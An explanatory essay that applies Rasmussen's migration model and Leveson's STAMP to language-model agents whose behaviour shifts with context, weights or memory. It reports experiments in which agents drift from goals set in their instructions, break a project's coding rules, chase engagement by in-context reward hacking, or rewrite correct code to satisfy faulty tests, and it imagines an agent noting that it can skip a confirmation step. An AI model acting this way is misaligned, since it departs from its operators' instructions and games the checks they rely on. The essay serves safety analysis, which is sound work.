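# AI agents that keep changing after deployment: adaptive controllers and drift toward unsafe operation

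## What do the drift model and STAMP say about controllers that change?

In safety engineering, a controller is a person, organisation or program that acts on a process to keep it within set limits. Thermostats, pilots, plant managers and aviation authorities are all controllers. A controller chooses its actions by a rule called its control algorithm, or control law in control engineering. When engineers search a design for hazards, they usually assume that an automated controller's algorithm stays the same until somebody installs a new one.

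That assumption is harder to defend for AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code, editing files and sending messages. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Its context is the text it is processing at a given moment, including its instructions and the results of its earlier actions. Some agents also have a persistent memory, which is text or data they save in one task and read in later ones. A change to the weights, context or memory can change what the agent does next, and the context and memory change during ordinary work, without any action by a developer.

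Drift is the systematic movement of a controller's behaviour toward the boundary of safe operation, beyond which it can cause an accident. A controller can change a great deal without drifting if its behaviour only varies at random or moves away from that boundary. The idea comes from the study of human organisations, above all from Jens Rasmussen's decades of work on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built it into an accident model called STAMP. Both did this work before language-model agents existed.

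### Rasmussen's model of migration

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) emphasizes that people at work hardly ever follow their instructions exactly. The writer of an instruction tends to consider one task in isolation, while the worker is doing several at once and meets circumstances the writer did not foresee. Even in nuclear power plants, researchers found operators modifying their procedures, for reasons that seemed rational given the workload. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, but Rasmussen thought this explained little, because breaking the rule was often established practice.

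Rasmussen wanted a model of what shapes behaviour. In his model, each possible way of doing a job is a point in a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the firm fails economically, and past the second, the workload becomes unacceptable to the people doing the work. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, past which people may lose control of the process. Any way of working inside all three gets the job done, so the job alone does not determine which one people choose.

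People try different ways of working as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compared the resulting variation in behaviour to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. Through these variations, people discover which ways of working take less effort, while management pushes to lower costs. The effort gradient leads behaviour away from the workload boundary, and the cost gradient leads it away from economic failure. Rasmussen concluded that behaviour will "very likely" migrate toward the remaining boundary, that of acceptable performance, and that an accident may follow if the crossing is irreversible.

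Rasmussen's comparison with physics can be taken further. A particle that jitters with no force on it wanders, but its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of time. A steady pull adds a displacement that grows in proportion to time, so even a weak pull eventually dominates. This is why the gradients matter much more than the size of the daily variation. But Rasmussen's diagram has no scale or underlying equation. It shows the direction of travel but not the speed, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether a given organisation will reach the boundary in a month or a century.

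Rasmussen argued that court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry revealed a systematic migration of organisational behaviour under competitive pressure, rather than a coincidence of independent errors. These cases show that the migration happens, but they are weaker evidence that it usually happens. Investigators who start from an accident will always find some path leading to it, and courts don't report on firms that felt the same pressure and stayed safe. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, nevertheless made it a general working assumption that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk. She added that good design can prevent the migration or operators can detect it from leading indicators, and that people and organisations can adapt and remain safe as long as they stay inside the safety constraints.

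### Why layered defences hide the movement

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree, and most of them began far from the ship's crew. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the passenger side of the business let too many people aboard, all of which affected the ship's stability. Operations managers had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the docking procedure changed. Managers added time pressure and standing orders, and the crew had developed working patterns and unsafe rules of thumb. Each of these people was trying to run one part of the business economically. None of them had the overall view that the tree gives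 an analyst of how their decisions combined.

Layered protection makes this worse. Designers of hazardous systems use "defence in depth", several redundant barriers any one of which should stop an accident. If one barrier lapses, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens. A crew that skips a check therefore arrives just as safely as a crew that makes it, and saves time. How far one person can safely deviate now depends on which barriers other people have already let lapse, which that person cannot know. Rasmussen concluded that when cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time. An ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour then triggers the accident, and if that variation had not occurred, another would have triggered it.

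Rasmussen distrusted the remedy of widening the margin between normal operation and the limit, because people adapt to a wider margin and use it up. He cited studies of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths, in which changes in behaviour offset the intended gain in safety. Once people have used up the margin, safety depends on whether they can still recover near the boundary. If a redesign has narrowed the zone where recovery is possible, or made the loss of control more abrupt, the new system can be more dangerous than the old one. Safety campaigns counter the cost gradient, but only for as long as someone keeps running them.

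Rasmussen recommended identifying the boundary explicitly, making it visible to the people working near it, and giving them a chance to learn how to cope there. He thought that operating close to a known boundary might well be both safer and more efficient than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. He admitted that this requires somebody to be able to say where the boundary lies. Predictive risk analysis can do that for a tightly coupled industrial plant, but he called it a research issue for more loosely structured work, which includes much of what people now give to AI agents.

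### Safety as a control problem

Rasmussen eventually described risk management as a control task. This requires identifying, for each hazard, the controllers, their goals, what they can do, and what they can observe of the actual state. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson adopted this view, extended it down to machinery and software, and applied it to a system's development as well as its operation.

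STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) attributes accidents to inadequate enforcement of safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. An accident can occur even when nothing breaks. Leveson's example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the vessel and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave everything as it was and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer held the water at a low rate and sounded the alarm, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the atmosphere. Every component had met its specification, but the specification lacked the constraint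 that water must be flowing whenever catalyst is.

From the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Leveson took four conditions that a controller must meet:

1. It must have a goal.
2. It must be able to affect the state of the system.
3. It must be, or contain, a model of the system.
4. It must be able to find out what state the system is in.

A thermostat has a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a thermometer and a very small model (the current temperature, the set temperature, and what heating does to a room). An air traffic controller also has goals, ways to act and feedback, but has a very large model. Leveson calls such a model the process model, meaning the controller's assumptions about the state and behaviour of the thing it controls. Feedback keeps these assumptions up to date.

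The process model and the control algorithm are easy to confuse, and Leveson's 2004 wording puts control laws inside the model. Her MIT colleague John Thomas separates them more clearly in his teaching slides, *STPA Introduction* (2024), where the process model holds the controller's beliefs and the control algorithm determines the appropriate actions given those beliefs. The distinction matters for anything that learns, because a change in behaviour does not by itself show that the algorithm has changed. For example, a thermostat behaves differently when it registers a colder room, but its algorithm stays the same.

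Many accidents happen because a controller's process model no longer matches the facts. The captain of the *Herald* gave the order to leave because he believed that the doors were closed, and the order was reasonable given that belief. Rasmussen's tree and Leveson's control loop complement each other here. The tree shows how the company came to operate so close to the limit, and the loop shows that the captain lacked feedback about the doors.

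Leveson arranges such loops in a hierarchy called the control structure. From top to bottom, its levels are legislatures, regulators and industry bodies, company management, project or operations management, human operators, automated controllers, and the physical process. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and receives reports on how well those constraints are working. Both the constraints and the reports take time. Standards can take years to write, and the technology may have changed by then.

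A person who supervises an automated controller needs two models, one of the process and one of the automation. Leveson gives the example of an airliner crash at Nagoya, where the pilots' idea of how the automation behaved did not match its design. In her cases the automation did not change, and the pilots had failed to understand it or had never received a proper explanation. If the automation changes while it is in use, a supervisor's correct model of it can become false within days, even if the supervisor makes no mistake.

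### How a control algorithm becomes unsafe

Leveson sorts the flaws that lead to accidents by where they occur in the control loop. A controller may issue inadequate commands, something may go wrong in carrying them out, or feedback may be missing, late or false. Inadequate commands can result from an unidentified hazard, a wrong process model, poor coordination between controllers that share a process, or a control algorithm that does not enforce the constraints. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to AI and makes the same point as the reactor story, that each AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard.

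Leveson's 2004 paper briefly lists three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate. It may be badly designed from the start, the process may change so that the algorithm no longer suits it, or the algorithm itself may change for the worse. Maintainers may modify an automated algorithm inadequately, while an algorithm carried out by a human may change through "various types of natural adaptation".

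Leveson calls the second route, in which the process changes but the algorithm does not, asynchronous evolution, a term she borrowed from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. It means that one part of a system changes without the matching change in the parts that depend on it. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, and it was lost on its first flight. Engineers designed the programming of implanted pacemakers for adults lying quietly in a doctor's office, but doctors later began implanting them in children. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, and one factor was that the fighters had new jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the helicopters could not receive. In each case somebody had good reasons for the change, but problems arose because other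 parts of the system stayed the same.

Hazard analysts have begun to list the same mismatch for AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) names as a hazard safeguards that do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. It derives the constraint that the system must detect such a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover. Leplat's idea applies directly here, since the model has changed while its safeguards have not.

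Leveson's division between changes made by maintainers and natural adaptation is harder to apply to an agent that accumulates notes from past tasks. The agent is automated, but no maintainer modifies it when it writes a note that a certain confirmation step is usually unnecessary, then reads the note the next week and skips the step. That looks much more like what a ferry crew does. The 2004 scheme covers automated controllers that maintainers change and people who adapt on their own, but not an automated controller that adapts on its own.

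In STAMP, Leveson describes a system as "a dynamic process that is continually adapting to achieve its ends". She argues that accidents happen when this adaptation fails to maintain safety, and that safety management should limit a system to safe changes while leaving it as much flexibility as possible. She repeats Rasmussen's argument about migration at length and agrees with it. STAMP assumes a fixed algorithm only for automated controllers and treats the rest of the structure as changing.

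Leveson's later book keeps the assumption and makes it more explicit. It repeats the passage on inadequate algorithms almost word for word. She also observes that control structures always change over time, particularly those that include people and organisations, and that physical devices change too, though usually more slowly and predictably. In a chapter on hazard analysis, she contrasts people with machines, a distinction she credits to Thomas. Automated systems have "basically static control algorithms", though someone may update them periodically, while humans alter theirs in response to feedback and changes in their goals. For example, the designers of cruise control choose a rule, such as opening the throttle in proportion to the gap between actual and desired speed, based on their own model of cars and roads. A human driver changes the rule when there is ice on the road or when running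 late, and with years of experience. Leveson adds that an automated controller must be designed with a single set of requirements.

In 2011 that was a fair description of nearly all the automation a safety engineer would meet, and it was useful in the analysis. Because a program's algorithm doesn't change on its own, an analyst can know and evaluate it, which Leveson contrasts with the much harder job of analysing a person. A supervisor can also learn it, and for this reason Leveson asks that automation be "learnable and understandable". Because changes arrive as planned modifications, an organisation can repeat the hazard analysis for each one, as she recommends. All three are harder with an agent that changes through its own work. The analyst's evaluation describes the agent as it was when tested, the supervisor's knowledge goes out of date, and there may be no recorded modification to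 prompt a new analysis.

The scheme's treatment of human controllers offers one way forward. Leveson tells analysts to look for the specific human behaviours that could lead to a hazard, without expecting them to write down a person's control algorithm. Where possible, they should also find out why people would behave that way. They should then design the rest of the system to eliminate those behaviours, make them rarer or compensate for them, since they can't redesign the person. Analysts could do most of this for a learning agent too, and it doesn't require a fixed algorithm. They would, however, have to foresee the worst the agent might do. Engineers have a century of accident reports to help them do this for human operators, but only a few years of reports for agents.

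## Does an agent that learns from its context have a fixed control algorithm?

The text a language-model agent processes can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, an agent that has read forty pages of its own results since Monday may handle the same request differently on Friday. Such an agent fits Leveson's description of automation as having a static algorithm if the text counts as input to the algorithm rather than as part of it.

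### Two ways to write down the same agent

The first answer is that the algorithm is fixed:

action = f(observation, history; weights)

The observation is the agent's latest input, such as the output of a command. The history is everything earlier in its context. The function f is the network's computation. The network actually gives a probability for each possible action and other software picks one, but this doesn't affect the argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines in-context learning as learning in which the parameters stay frozen and only the hidden states change. Hidden states are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the prompt.

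The second answer is that the algorithm shifts:

action = g_h(observation), where g_h(observation) = f(observation, h; weights)

Each history h determines a rule, g_h, for turning an observation into an action. After an hour of work, h is longer and g_h may have changed. An engineer with the weights file has f, but a supervisor who watches how the agent responds to a certain kind of request sees only g_h.

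The second formula regroups the first, so no experiment could show that one is right and the other wrong. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove the stronger result that any agent, defined as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, behaves as if it were switching among a set of simpler agents after each new experience. Infinitely many sets fit this description, and none needs to contain the agent itself. The theorem covers thermostats as well as language models, so being able to describe an agent as switching doesn't show that it learns. It is more useful to ask whether the agent's response to the same observation depends on its history. An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on at 18 degrees whatever happened yesterday.

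In a language-model agent, the controller's process model is hard to separate from its control algorithm, because text in the context can change both. A log entry reporting a full disk changes the process model, the agent's beliefs about the system. A note recommending that it skip a confirmation step, or twenty earlier cases in which it skipped the step, changes the control algorithm, its rule for acting. The same weights process all of this text. An analyst therefore can't treat the algorithm as known and study only the process model.

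### Adaptive controllers raised the same question

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters during operation. Åström's *Adaptive Control* (1987) describes the usual design as two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary controller acting on a process. The outer loop, or adaptation loop, estimates how the process behaves and resets the inner controller's parameters accordingly.

In one of his examples, the controller models each new output y as θ times the previous output plus the control action u. It doesn't know θ, so it estimates θ by least squares and applies u = −θy to cancel the expected output. If we work his formula out one measurement at a time, it comes to three lines:

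S ← S + (previous y)²

θ ← θ + (previous y × current y) / S

u = −θ × (current y)

If two successive outputs have the same sign, the last correction was too weak and θ rises. If the signs differ, the correction overshot and θ falls. Suppose θ starts at 0.5, so an output of 1 produces the action −0.5. Once θ has reached 0.9, the same output produces −0.9. An operator would say that the control law has changed, but the three lines of code are the same, and θ and S are internal states of a fixed rule. The rule is nonlinear because it multiplies one state by another, and Åström accordingly classifies adaptive controllers as nonlinear feedback systems with a special structure.

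Engineers still speak of changing parameters because they assume that θ changes slowly compared with y, which lets them treat the inner loop as an ordinary controller over short periods. Åström contrasts this with a controller derived from stochastic control theory, which does not separate parameters from state. That controller keeps a "hyperstate", a probability distribution over everything uncertain, including the process's parameters and its current state. Engineers can compute the function from hyperstate to action in advance, and only the hyperstate changes during operation.

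Suppose a process's output y changes by b times the control action, and the controller's estimate of b has standard deviation σ. Looking one step ahead, the best action is −(estimate × y) / (estimate² + σ²). If the estimate is 1 and the output is 1, the action is −1 when there is no uncertainty, and the same formula gives −0.5 when σ = 1. A language model's context is more like a hyperstate than a slowly changing θ, because a single new sentence can change the next action as much as the previous thousand did.

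A fixed rule can also behave violently. Åström describes a controller, due to Nussbaum, whose gain is θ² cos θ, where θ grows as long as the output differs from zero. The gain therefore swings between positive and negative with increasing force until it finds a value that works. In Åström's simulation it started with the wrong sign and recovered, but he warned that the control actions can be quite violent. (Whether an adaptive controller is stable is a separate matter from whether one can write it as a fixed rule.)

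### An attention layer that learns

Language models are transformers, networks built largely from attention layers. An attention layer compares a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key. It then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention scales the weights so that they sum to one, and linear attention skips this step.

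von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, which moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. An example with small numbers shows how.

Suppose a model predicts w times its input x, starts with w = 0, and is given the pairs (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4). The error is half the sum of (wx − y)² over the pairs. Its slope with respect to w is the sum of (wx − y)x, which at w = 0 is −(2 + 8) = −10. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves w to 1, so the model now predicts 3 for the input 3.

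A linear attention layer can take the same pairs, with the inputs as keys, the targets as values, and 3 as the query. The layer multiplies the total by 0.1.

| Pair in context | Key × query | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,2) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2,4) | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| (3,6), added later | 9 | 6 | 54 |

With two pairs the output is 0.1 × 30 = 3, the same number. Adding the third pair gives 0.1 × 84 = 8.4. Gradient descent on all three pairs gives the same result, because w moves to 2.8 and 2.8 × 3 = 8.4. But the layer doesn't store 2.8 anywhere, and none of its weights changed. The layer is one function of the pairs and the query under the first description, while under the second it is a rule that changes from "multiply by 1" after two pairs to "multiply by 2.8" after three.

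The right answer is 6, because the second number in every pair is double the first. The layer's prediction is 3 too low with two examples and 2.4 too high with three. A fourth correct pair, (4,8), would bring the prediction to 18. So even when every pair is correct, a fixed rule's prediction grows from half the right answer to three times the right answer as its context grows. The version that von Oswald and colleagues use divides by the number of pairs, which gives 1.5 with two pairs and 2.8 with three.

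### Do trained language models do this?

The example shows that a transformer can contain a learning algorithm. Around the same time, three groups argued that trained transformers contain something like one. Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, in which a model acquires many hypotheses about its text during training and the prompt shifts probability among them. Akyürek and colleagues constructed a stack of transformer layers that performs a gradient step, and found that trained transformers did as well as models fitted by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that these results left unclear whether training finds weights like the constructed ones.

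Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on a stream of regression problems, each with a new hidden rule and ten examples. The trained layers reached the same error as one step of gradient descent, and their predictions aligned almost perfectly with those of that step. The match held on inputs scaled differently from those in training. Mixing the learned weights with weights constructed to perform a gradient step left the error unchanged, which is good evidence that training had found the same solution. The researchers expected this result to explain only part of what full transformers do.

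Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that these results are weak evidence about real language models. The transformers in the experiments were trained on sequences of regression examples, so they were trained directly to learn in context, whereas language models are trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. The constructed weights are also implausible. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also needs a weight that depends on the number of examples, even though that number varies from prompt to prompt.

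Shen and colleagues' most general objection is that language models are sensitive to the order of their examples, which they confirmed on LLaMA-7B by shuffling eight examples ten ways. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, and so does the layer in the table above, because it only adds. The models' sensitivity to order therefore rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not with every algorithm that takes its examples one by one. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

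Other work has questioned which algorithm a transformer uses to learn from its context. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis in which a transformer that reads its examples in sequence performs gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks, so it may never settle on the best answer. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), transformers trained for in-context regression fail when the distribution of prompts shifts, but a true least-squares procedure would not. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the mechanism varies with the network's depth and the noise in its input, and that most studies infer the algorithm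 from behaviour or from constructed weights without examining the network's internals.

I take from this dispute that nobody can currently write down a language model's learning rule the way Åström wrote down his controller's.

### Newer accounts of what the context does

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made the shifting description exact for a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small network that begins with a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for some query without the context, and a′ its output with the context. They look for a change M to the weights such that (W + M)a = Wa′, and the smallest one is

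M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Running the model with the context then gives the same output as running it without the context on the altered weights. For example, with single numbers, if W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 1.5, then M = 1, and both Wa′ and (W + M)a equal 3. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

But M depends on the query. If another query gives a = 2 and a′ = 2.2, then M = 0.2. So in general no single change of weights exactly reproduces a context's effect on every query, although Dherin and colleagues could approximate one by averaging over many queries in a small model. They also note that the hardware never performs this update and that the identity holds for any weights, even untrained ones. The equivalence alone therefore can't show that a model learns anything useful. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics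 of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the equivalence to every position in the text and to later, more realistic blocks, and tested it on simple regression.

Evidence from inside the network gives some support to the fixed description. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three language models of three to four billion parameters as they labelled sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. For a new sentence, about ninety later heads compare its class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. The mechanism stays the same, and the prompt supplies the classes and labels it looks up.

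Replacing one example sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, cut the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the odds by about 8%. The lookup starts only once some label has appeared twice. Before then, the reading heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label, so a repeated label can switch on a behaviour that was absent one line earlier. Gao and Gao studied only labelling with two classes and left out instructions and long tasks, which make up most of what agents do.

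A third approach is to predict the behaviour without modelling the mechanism. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) developed the Bayesian idea. They filled a model's context with up to 128 answers typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured how often its next answer matched the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match rate rose slowly, then very fast, then levelled off. A simple formula for accumulating evidence predicted the held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. It gives the log-odds of the persona as b + γN^(1−α), where b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the degree to which later examples count for less.

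Suppose b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5 (illustrative values). The model then matches the persona 12% of the time with 16 examples, 50% with 64 and 88% with 144. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of curve and calculates the context length at which a model reaches 50%, which is 64 examples for the values above.

These curves describe averages on yes-or-no questions in fairly small models. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derived guarantees for a simplified transformer that attends to every position equally, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models over many turns. The models inferred hidden structure from the evidence, and larger models did this better, but their predictions remained poorly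 calibrated. Some departures from rational updating appeared only in the intermediate turns, so a test of only the final answer could miss them.

### What depends on the answer

A test measures f at particular histories. If a developer runs ten thousand tasks and starts each with an empty context, the test covers only short histories. When the controller is described as shifting with context, the developer has tested the controllers that exist early in a task and none that exist later. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object on similar grounds to benchmarks divided into separate episodes, because such benchmarks suit agents that learn a task and then stop learning. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites evidence that accumulated history can substantially change a model's stated beliefs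 and its behavior, and deliberately uses this effect as a form of memory.

Even if an agent's algorithm is called fixed, nobody can test it fully. Åström's example controller is also a fixed rule with internal states, but it has only two, and a tester can try the whole range of both. An agent's context can hold many thousands of words, and nobody can try every text. Leveson's assumption that analysts can know and evaluate an automated algorithm therefore depends on the program having few relevant internal states as well as staying the same.

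The two descriptions also differ on what counts as a new version, and so on when to repeat the hazard analysis. If only the weights and the surrounding software count, an agent remains the same version throughout a month of use. If the history also counts, every word creates a new version, and no organisation could repeat the analysis that often. A workable compromise would be to state which histories the analysis covers, for instance by their length and where the text may come from, and to repeat the analysis for anything outside that range. This rule would have required a new analysis of the software reused on Ariane 5, because it had been analysed only for Ariane 4's trajectory.

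Because f is fixed, an operator can reset the agent, which a supervisor cannot do with a ferry crew. If the operator clears the context and restores the original instructions, f receives the same inputs as in the test and gives the same probabilities. For example, deleting the third pair from the attention layer's context returns its prediction from 8.4 to exactly 3.

Stopping the learning is different from resetting the agent. Åström describes auto-tuning, in which engineers run the adaptation loop until performance is satisfactory and then disconnect it. The controller keeps the parameters it has reached, good or bad, and doesn't return to the earlier ones. A reset doesn't undo the agent's effects on the world, so files it deleted stay deleted. If the agent loads saved notes when it starts, its starting history also differs from the one that was tested.

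The fixed description fails when something outside the agent changes the weights. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on new examples, and each training step subtracts a multiple of the average gradient from the weights. The same observation and history can then produce a different action, so f with the old weights no longer describes the agent. A fixed description could instead count the weights as part of the state and the training procedure as part of the rule. That works for Åström's controller, whose three-line update rule is inside the device. For a deployed language model, the rule would have to include the company's future training data and its staff's decisions about when to train, which nobody can write down in advance. Clearing the context doesn't undo a change to the weights, so an operator who wants the tested controller back needs a saved copy of the old weights.

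## How does an agent's behaviour change within a single long task?

An agent that works all day on one task may start with two pages of instructions in its context and finish with several hundred pages of commands, outputs and remarks. Any change in its behaviour during the task comes from that text and disappears when an operator clears the context.

An agent that does worse late in a long task may have changed in one of three ways. Its behaviour may have drifted steadily in one direction. It may have become more variable, so that repeated runs of the same task end further apart. Or it may have lost competence and now fails at things it is still trying to do. An experiment that can detect one of these changes often can't detect the others.

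### Longer tasks fail more often even if the agent stays the same

Success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. In one set of tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), variants of OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, and 41%, 26% and 7% of the time at successively longer ones.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fits curves to the results of 10,664 runs by nine models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric curve, in which an agent has the same chance p of getting through each step, and so a chance pⁿ of getting through n steps. With p = 0.99, an agent gets through ten steps 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time. Because p stays constant, these results are what we would expect if the growing context had no effect on the agent. In the other eight combinations, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some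 length and then collapsed. This suggests that the agent changes during the task, but only by becoming less competent.

Strong models can look more erratic on long tasks simply because they have begun to fail sometimes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. Variability more than doubled for the four strongest models, while for the other six it barely changed or fell. Some of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A pass-or-fail result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. If a model's success rate falls from 95% to 80%, its variance rises from 0.05 to 0.16. Mistral Nemo, one of the weak models, fell from 54% to 8%, which lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.07.

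To show drift, an experiment needs a choice that the agent could easily make either way, and a record of which option its instructions require.

### Fading instructions and copied behaviour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built such a test around a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) gave the agent a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent traded stocks each simulated quarter, and no stock served both this goal and the rival goal of profit. The agent also received news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the rival goal, but no orders to switch to it.

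The drift score compares a run with the pressure to a run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. If it does better under pressure, the score is zero. An agent that lands ten points below the baseline in one run and ten points above it in the next therefore gets an average score of 0.05, even though its average behaviour has not changed. Small scores can come from variability alone.

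Arike and colleagues measured goal drift in four models from 2024. With a plain system prompt, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was reducing emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. This was not enough in a harder version, in which the agent first pursued the rival goal as a temporary means and then had to switch back. Drift grew with the length of the first phase in every model, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and only sometimes failed to sell old ones.

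One possible cause of change within a long task is that early instructions lose influence as text accumulates. A model's attention weights sum to one, so each new token (a word or word fragment) reduces the share left for the instructions. If a rule takes up 50 tokens, and each gets 100 times the attention weight of an ordinary token, the rule gets 83% of the attention among 1,000 ordinary tokens but only 5% among 100,000. Real models have many attention heads, and some may stay fixed on the rule, so this dilution is possible but not inevitable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

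The other possible explanation for drift is imitation, in which the agent learns in context, as described in the last section, from its own record. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effect of imitation from that of distance. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift mostly fell well below its original level, so distance alone explained little. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings, drift increased with the number of such turns. The agents were apparently copying the form of their earlier replies. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

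A later experiment supports the imitation explanation more directly. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them drifted beyond minor fluctuations over thirty quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini still did. They then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for thirty quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, although the system prompt still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal.

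Drift under plain pressure has largely disappeared in this test, but drift inherited from a weaker agent's record persists in many models. This inherited drift varied widely between runs, and most models recovered when Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room. Some of it may be poor execution. When the goal changed in one version, models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use the whole budget.

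The direction in which a coding agent drifts can depend on what the model already favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve programming tasks in random order, so that a rise in violations could not be explained by later tasks being harder. In one test, the project's instructions required a fast, cached login check, while comments in the code contained arguments for a more secure one. GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking them in every run. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted little.

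The comments accumulated as the context grew, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of hearing more arguments. Without the comments, some violations still became more frequent, but a second check for deliberate violations found none. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the violations that did occur may have been failures of capability.

### Feedback that rewards a side effect

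An agent that acts, reads the result and tries again is optimising something, even if nobody trains it. Suppose it revises a social-media post after each check of the engagement figures, and angrier posts get more clicks. The angry version is then in its context as the successful one, and the next revision starts from there. Pan and colleagues studied this kind of optimisation in 2024. Researchers call the result in-context reward hacking, by analogy with the way a model in training learns to exploit loopholes in its reward signal.

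*COBALT* (2026) describes an experiment with programming tasks in which some test cases were wrong. The models could edit only their own code, not the tests, so a model with a correct program had to leave it unchanged while a faulty test kept reporting failure. Even the latest models evaluated changed correct code a considerable number of times. Further training on such cases reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

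Because the faulty test requires a specific wrong answer, an experiment like this can show an agent moving toward that answer. It is weaker evidence of why the agent does so. A model that mistakenly trusts the failed test will also rewrite its program, without intending to game the test.

### Leaving the assistant's character in conversation

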